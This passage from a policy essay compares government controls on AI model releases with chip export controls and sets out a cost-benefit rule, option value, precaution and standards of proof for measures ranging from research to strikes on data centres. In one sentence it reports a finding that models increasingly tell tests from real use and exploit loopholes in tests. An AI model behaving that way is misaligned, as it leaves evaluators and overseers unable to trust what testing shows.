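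After the letter to Anthropic, declining the voluntary route looked risky. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored it. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared OpenAI for a full launch on 8 July. A company that waits for permission is in much the same position as one that needs a licence, although a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

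Criticism has come from both left and right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system involuntary licensing in practice. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that it may be worse than a formal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must decide on technical grounds and allow appeals.

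Secrecy makes these criticisms hard to answer. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials withheld key documents from a non-profit group that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out.

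Cloud Watch (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports that open-weight models fall outside the review. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Testing it beforehand therefore matters more than it does for a closed model, which the company can withdraw if testers missed something.

### Acting on models compared with acting on chips

Even the clumsy order of June was narrower than a chip control. It cut off access to two models for less than three weeks, and people could use others in the meantime. A chip control affects everything buyers might have done with the chips, often for years. A model control can be even narrower than the June order if the developer blocks only hacking requests. But filters make mistakes, and Anthropic's users had already complained that Fable's filters were too broad.

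Model controls also work much faster. Anthropic switched off its models within hours, whereas a shortage of chips takes months or years to hold back a rival. But model controls work this quickly only if the company runs the model on its own servers and obeys the government imposing them. The United States can't switch off a Chinese model, or one that people have already downloaded.

Controls on models are easier to abuse than controls on chips. An official who decides when a model may be released can favor one company over a competitor, or demand that the model avoid certain opinions. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other party. That case is hypothetical, but the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance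 or autonomous warfare. An official who controls chips has less influence over any particular model's output.

Chip controls also have this problem to some extent. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends private letters imposing licence requirements on companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But most of the main chip rules are public, so companies can see whether officials treat them and their competitors alike.

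Congress could make model controls safer without making them slow. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the decision and courts can review it. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models through a statutory process. Officials would need independent technical advice, so it is worrying that staff at the federal centre for AI testing were asked to report informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) disclosed in November. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre, which is fairly cheap compared with the $301 million BIS is seeking for all export enforcement.

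### What supporters of compute controls can reply

Supporters of compute controls have a strong argument that defences may not be ready in time. Replacing old hospital software or training enough security staff can take years, while an open-weight model with a new hacking ability may arrive in six months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. But they would use the time gained to build defences, because a cheaper way of training models could suddenly end any protection that nonproliferation gives.

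A simple calculation shows why a delay and faster repairs work well together. Suppose maintainers fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month and nobody adds new ones. An open-weight model that can exploit the remaining flaws arrives after six months, or after nine and a half if chip controls cause the delay of three and a half months estimated earlier.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Unfixed after 6 months | Unfixed after 9.5 months |
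|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 74 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 26 per cent | 12 per cent |

At the slow repair rate, the delay protects only a few more systems. Faster repairs help far more, even with no delay. They also make the delay more useful, because the delay then halves the number of flaws left. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's priorities on misuse, but also supports combining the measures when a government already has other reasons for the chip controls.

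Supporters can also object that a control on a finished model comes too late, because thieves may steal its files and competitors can distil it. Better security would help prevent theft, and Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to help AI companies resist foreign spies. But a rule about release does not cover models that developers use internally, including for automated research, so a laboratory could still lose control of a system it never intended to sell.

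Rules about internal use would fill part of this gap and still be milder than a compute cap. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report confidentially on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fist and colleagues also propose danger thresholds for automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company could keep all its chips, and its customers could keep using its models.

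Such rules depend on honest reporting, and one government can enforce them only on companies within its jurisdiction. A rival state would have little reason to trust the reports, so an international limit would still need a way to verify how developers use their chips. Resilience and model controls also do not stop a rival's army from using AI. A government that wants to slow a foreign military programme has no obvious milder substitute for restricting the most powerful chips and chipmaking tools.

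Repairs and DNA screening are milder measures against misuse, but they are unfinished. A compute restriction might be justified while that work is under way, since unbuilt defences protect nobody. The justification weakens with every year in which the government could have funded the work but didn't. A compute restriction aimed at misuse should therefore expire on a fixed date, and lawmakers should renew it only if the government has funded the defences that would make it unnecessary.

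## How uncertainty about capability changes the judgement

A government that finds no adequate milder measure still has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify a restriction. In Sullivan and Feldman's analysis, chip policy depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence, which nobody can answer yet. Governments can still choose sensibly without that answer, because some measures are worth taking even at a 20 per cent chance of danger, while others would be wrong even at 60 per cent.

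### A simple rule

A restriction is worth imposing if *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, where:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real;
- *e* is the share of the loss that the measure would avert;
- *L* is the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts;
- *C* is the expected cost of acting, including the chance that the measure itself goes badly wrong.

The numbers used with this rule are illustrative and are not estimates of the actual danger from AI. They are in arbitrary units of harm, with *L* set at 1,000.

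| Measure | Expected cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Worth it if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip control | 5 | 5% of 1,000 = 50 | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| Strike that averts 10% | 20 + (10% of 500) = 70 | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| Strike that averts 5% | 20 + (10% of 500) = 70 | 5% of 1,000 = 50 | No probability suffices |

The strike causes 20 units of harm in deaths and damage, and carries a 10 per cent risk of a war that would cause another 500. If it averts only 5 per cent of the loss, it does more harm than good even when the danger is certain. Better evidence about AI can't justify such a strike, because the strike would still prevent too little of the loss.

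How much of the danger a restriction averts can be as uncertain as the danger itself, because a delay helps only if somebody uses it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading laboratory that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without letting a rival overtake it. In this scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. If the laboratory spent all its compute on that research, it would need at least 17.2 months to make the model safe enough, and it has at most 30. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed (17.2 / 30), no plan could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

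If productivity were somewhat above that minimum, a laboratory that did its safety research first could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, averting almost nine-tenths of the expected loss. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the five-year value of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years. Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show how much the result depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. The American chip controls include no plan for using the time they gain, so their *e* against loss of control is probably small.

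### Preparing now and deciding later

The rule so far assumes that a government must act now or never. Governments can often prepare now and decide later. This has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose preparation costs 1 now and lets the government impose the same chip control later if evidence confirms the danger.

| Choice | Net benefit at *p* = 10% | Net benefit at *p* = 40% |
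|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | (0.1 × 50) − 5 = 0 | (0.4 × 50) − 5 = 15 |
| Prepare, and the warning always comes in time | 0.1 × (50 − 5) − 1 = 3.5 | 0.4 × (50 − 5) − 1 = 17 |
| Prepare, and the warning comes too late half the time | 0.1 × 0.5 × (50 − 5) − 1 = 1.25 | 0.4 × 0.5 × (50 − 5) − 1 = 8 |

Preparing is better at both probabilities if the warning is reliable, because the government then imposes the control only if the danger is real. If the warning is unreliable, preparing is still better at 10 per cent, but at 40 per cent it yields 8, compared with 15 for restricting at once.

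Preparing yields 45 × *p* × *w* − 1, where *w* is the chance that a real danger gives a timely warning, so halving *w* lowers the yield as much as halving *p*. At a *p* of 20 per cent, preparing beats restricting now only if *w* is above 67 per cent. At a *p* of 40 per cent, *w* has to be above 89 per cent. Once *p* passes 80 per cent, restricting now is better even if a timely warning is certain.

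A warning is timely only if the government can still impose the control and the control can take effect before the harm occurs. A chip shortage takes months or years to hold back a rival, so the warning has to come that much earlier. Faster AI progress strengthens the case for early action because it makes the danger more likely and leaves less time to respond.

### Whether the evidence will arrive in time

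Governments commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described an "evidence dilemma" in which officials often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an advance before much evidence about it exists. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In terms of the rule, the first mistake is adopting and keeping a measure with a low *e*, and the second is relying on a warning with a low *w*.

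Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This bears directly on *w*, because developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. METR has also had difficulty finding tests hard enough for the latest models, which is another reason to doubt that a warning would come in time. But METR detected Anthropic's acceleration once it had access to the company's records, so governments can improve their chances of a warning by demanding such access.

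The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether the evidence that would change an AI policy is likely to arrive before the harm becomes permanent, and whether anyone can collect it sooner. Waiting for experts to agree is a poor substitute for asking these questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that experts may disagree until events settle the matter, and that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timescales.

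Climate policy involves a similar choice between acting early and waiting to learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may be close. By the same reasoning, the case for restricting AI early is stronger if automated research compounds, and the case for waiting is stronger if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

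A restriction can also slow learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by expanding it, from learning by waiting, in which the effects become clearer with time. They assume that expansion is irreversible, so going slowly now keeps open the choice of stopping later. They prove that a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer is learning. But the proof covers only one regulator and one developer, and leaves out foreign rivals and enforcement.

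Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 public call to pause giant AI experiments now looks premature, because later models did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects evidence to arrive during a pause, but it is weaker as a judgement on the danger, since a risk may have been serious even if the harm never happened.

Other economists favour gradual adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society learns about risks over time, it should adopt a new technology slowly at first. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and use any trial results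 to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. This would suit closed models better than open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw.

### What precaution requires

The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

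The precautionary principle gives no guidance here if it means, as some people take it to, that anything possibly catastrophic should be forbidden until somebody proves it safe. It would then forbid both building superintelligence and bombing the people who are building it, since either could lead to catastrophe.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a more useful version, written for health and the environment. Officials must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the available science. If the risk is still uncertain, they may act, but their measures must be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and free of arbitrary discrimination. They must also compare the consequences of acting and of not acting, and should not aim for zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only option, but in other cases it is right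 to fund research or do nothing. The Commission also warns against using precaution as disguised protectionism, which is a good reason to distrust a chip control meant mainly to protect a commercial lead.

The Commission requires governments to review precautionary measures as the science develops. Suppose the chip control's cost of 5 accrues evenly over its life, and a review halfway through reliably shows whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government lifts the control and saves 2.5. The control is then worth imposing if 50*p* exceeds 5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above about 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without a review. A credible promise to review a restriction can therefore justify imposing it on weaker evidence.

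Under the Commission's approach, a measure may stay in force while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is unacceptable. A restriction on AI could therefore last forever, because each new model raises new questions. A fixed expiry date works better, because supporters then have to justify the restriction again.

The Commission would sometimes require a producer to show that its product is safe, but not as a general rule. This requirement suits a company that wants to release a powerful model, because the company holds most of the relevant information. Applying it between rival states would be dangerous, because no government can prove that it has no secret AI project, and a state that demanded such proof could justify attacking almost any other state.

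### Losses that swamp every cost

Some people think preventing human extinction would justify any harm. If *L* includes all the people who would have lived in the future, it might be 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. The threshold for the strike that averts 10 per cent of the danger then falls from 70 per cent to 0.07 per cent. If *L* is infinite, any measure with the slightest chance of helping passes, and the rule gives no basis for ranking a measure that averts half the danger above one that averts a thousandth. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that calculations with infinite losses tend to produce absurd conclusions.

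Counting the enormous loss on only one side is a mistake, because a war between nuclear powers might also destroy civilisation. Suppose the strike has a 10 per cent chance of causing a war, and that war has a 1 per cent chance of leading to the same loss *L*. The strike then has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing *L*. Since it averts 10 per cent of *L* when the danger is real, *p* has to exceed 1 per cent for the strike to be worthwhile, however large *L* is. If the strike averts only 1 per cent of *L*, *p* has to exceed 10 per cent.

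A long halt might also prevent AI from helping to stop another catastrophe, such as a pandemic. A government should therefore compare the total chance of catastrophe with and without the measure.

The comparison also has to include the possibility that a measure fails. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the possible errors in deciding on a treaty to halt work towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing the treaty could lead to extinction. A country that wrongly halts would give up economic, military and medical benefits, and might fall behind countries that didn't halt. States could also sign the treaty, lose the benefits and suffer the catastrophe anyway because somebody cheated, so the case for halting is less clear than the first two errors alone suggest.

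### When experts disagree about the probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group at 25 per cent. If these figures are used for *p*, the concerned group should support the illustrative chip control and the sceptics should reject it. Neither group should support the strike, so a government can rule it out without settling their dispute.

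Averaging the two figures does not settle the dispute over chips, because the choice of average would decide the policy and nothing about AI gives a reason to prefer one over the other. The ordinary average is 12.6 per cent, just above the control's threshold. The geometric mean, which gives the sceptics' very low figure more influence, is 1.6 per cent. That is too low to justify even preparation, which needs a *p* of at least 2.2 per cent (1 / 45).

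Lohn solves this by separating randomness from ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the share among the sides seen. But the chance could be as low as 1/6, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all of them do. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and uses the gap between them to measure ignorance.

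The same estimate of 25 per cent can reflect very different states of knowledge. One expert may have strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, so Belief and Plausibility are both 25 per cent. Another may know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent. For the second expert, cheap research to reduce that ignorance is clearly worthwhile, but the evidence is far too weak to justify an attack.

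Uncertainty about AI capability suggests allowing cheap and reversible measures when a danger is plausible, and violent ones only when the evidence for it is strong. Even the cheap measures need a limit, because almost any danger that nobody has studied is plausible, and a government that acted on plausibility alone would soon be preparing for everything. It should give priority to preparations that are useful against several dangers or that show whether a danger is real.

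Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and keep such probabilities out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for us to estimate its probability from history, and that we have no good theory for calculating it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms from AI, so analysts can't list all the outcomes that need probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also think a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

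This is a strong objection to precise estimates, but a government that avoids numbers still takes a position on the risk. On the illustrative figures, officials who refuse the chip control are acting as if *p* were below 10 per cent. They can work out this threshold without knowing *p*, then judge whether the evidence puts *p* clearly above or below it. If it doesn't, Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for robust policies is a good guide. It supports preparation, which loses only 1 if the danger turns out not to exist.

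### Mistaken attacks and the standard of proof

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed Al-Shifa, a factory in Sudan that made medicines, because US officials believed it was involved in making a nerve agent. The 9/11 Commission later reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. A data centre is at least as hard to judge from outside as that factory was.

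In the earlier example of an agency watching for a rival's bid for dominance, only about 32 per cent of reports of danger were correct. On such a report, the illustrative chip control would gain about 11 units on average (0.32 × 50 − 5), while the strike would lose about 38 (0.32 × 100 − 70). The strike would be worthwhile only if the agency cut its false alarms from 10 per cent of harmless years to about 2 per cent, whereas the chip control would be worth imposing even at 40 per cent. These figures leave out the chance that the victim of a mistaken attack would start a secret project, as Iraq did after Osirak.

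Irreversible and violent measures should require stronger evidence for two further reasons. Officials can later lift a mistaken export control and avoid some of its harm, but they can't reverse the deaths or war that a strike might cause. They are also likely to misjudge *p*, especially if they are frightened or have already promised to act. If they believe it is 75 per cent and it is actually 50, the chip control still gains 20, but the strike loses 20. They should therefore attack only when the evidence puts the danger well above the threshold.

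Courts follow similar reasoning when they require more proof to imprison someone than to settle a dispute over money. For AI, the standards might look like this:

| Measure | What the government should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Research, reporting and verification tools | A credible way in which AI could cause the harm |
| Export control | Good evidence that the capability matters and that the control will delay it, with regular reviews |
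| Treaty cap | A serious danger accepted by independent experts from several countries, and inspectors able to catch major cheating |
| Covert sabotage | Specific evidence that this project is dangerous, and no time for a milder measure |
| Open attack | Strong evidence about this project from several independent sources, a chance for its owner to answer, and good reason to think that destroying the site would prevent the harm |

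### Waiting can be irreversible too

A high standard of proof protects people from mistaken restrictions, but it also allows some real dangers to grow. No government can recall a dangerous open-weight model once a developer has released it. Barnett warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so officials may not know when they have waited too long to act.

This is a reason to use milder measures earlier, while the evidence is still incomplete, but not to lower the standard for an attack. An attack would be just as deadly if the evidence were wrong, and it could not recall a released model. On the illustrative numbers, as the danger becomes more certain, it justifies preparation at about 2 per cent and a chip control at 10 per cent, but could not justify a strike until 70 per cent. A government that refuses to act until the evidence is overwhelming may find that the mild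 measures no longer work and only violent ones are left.
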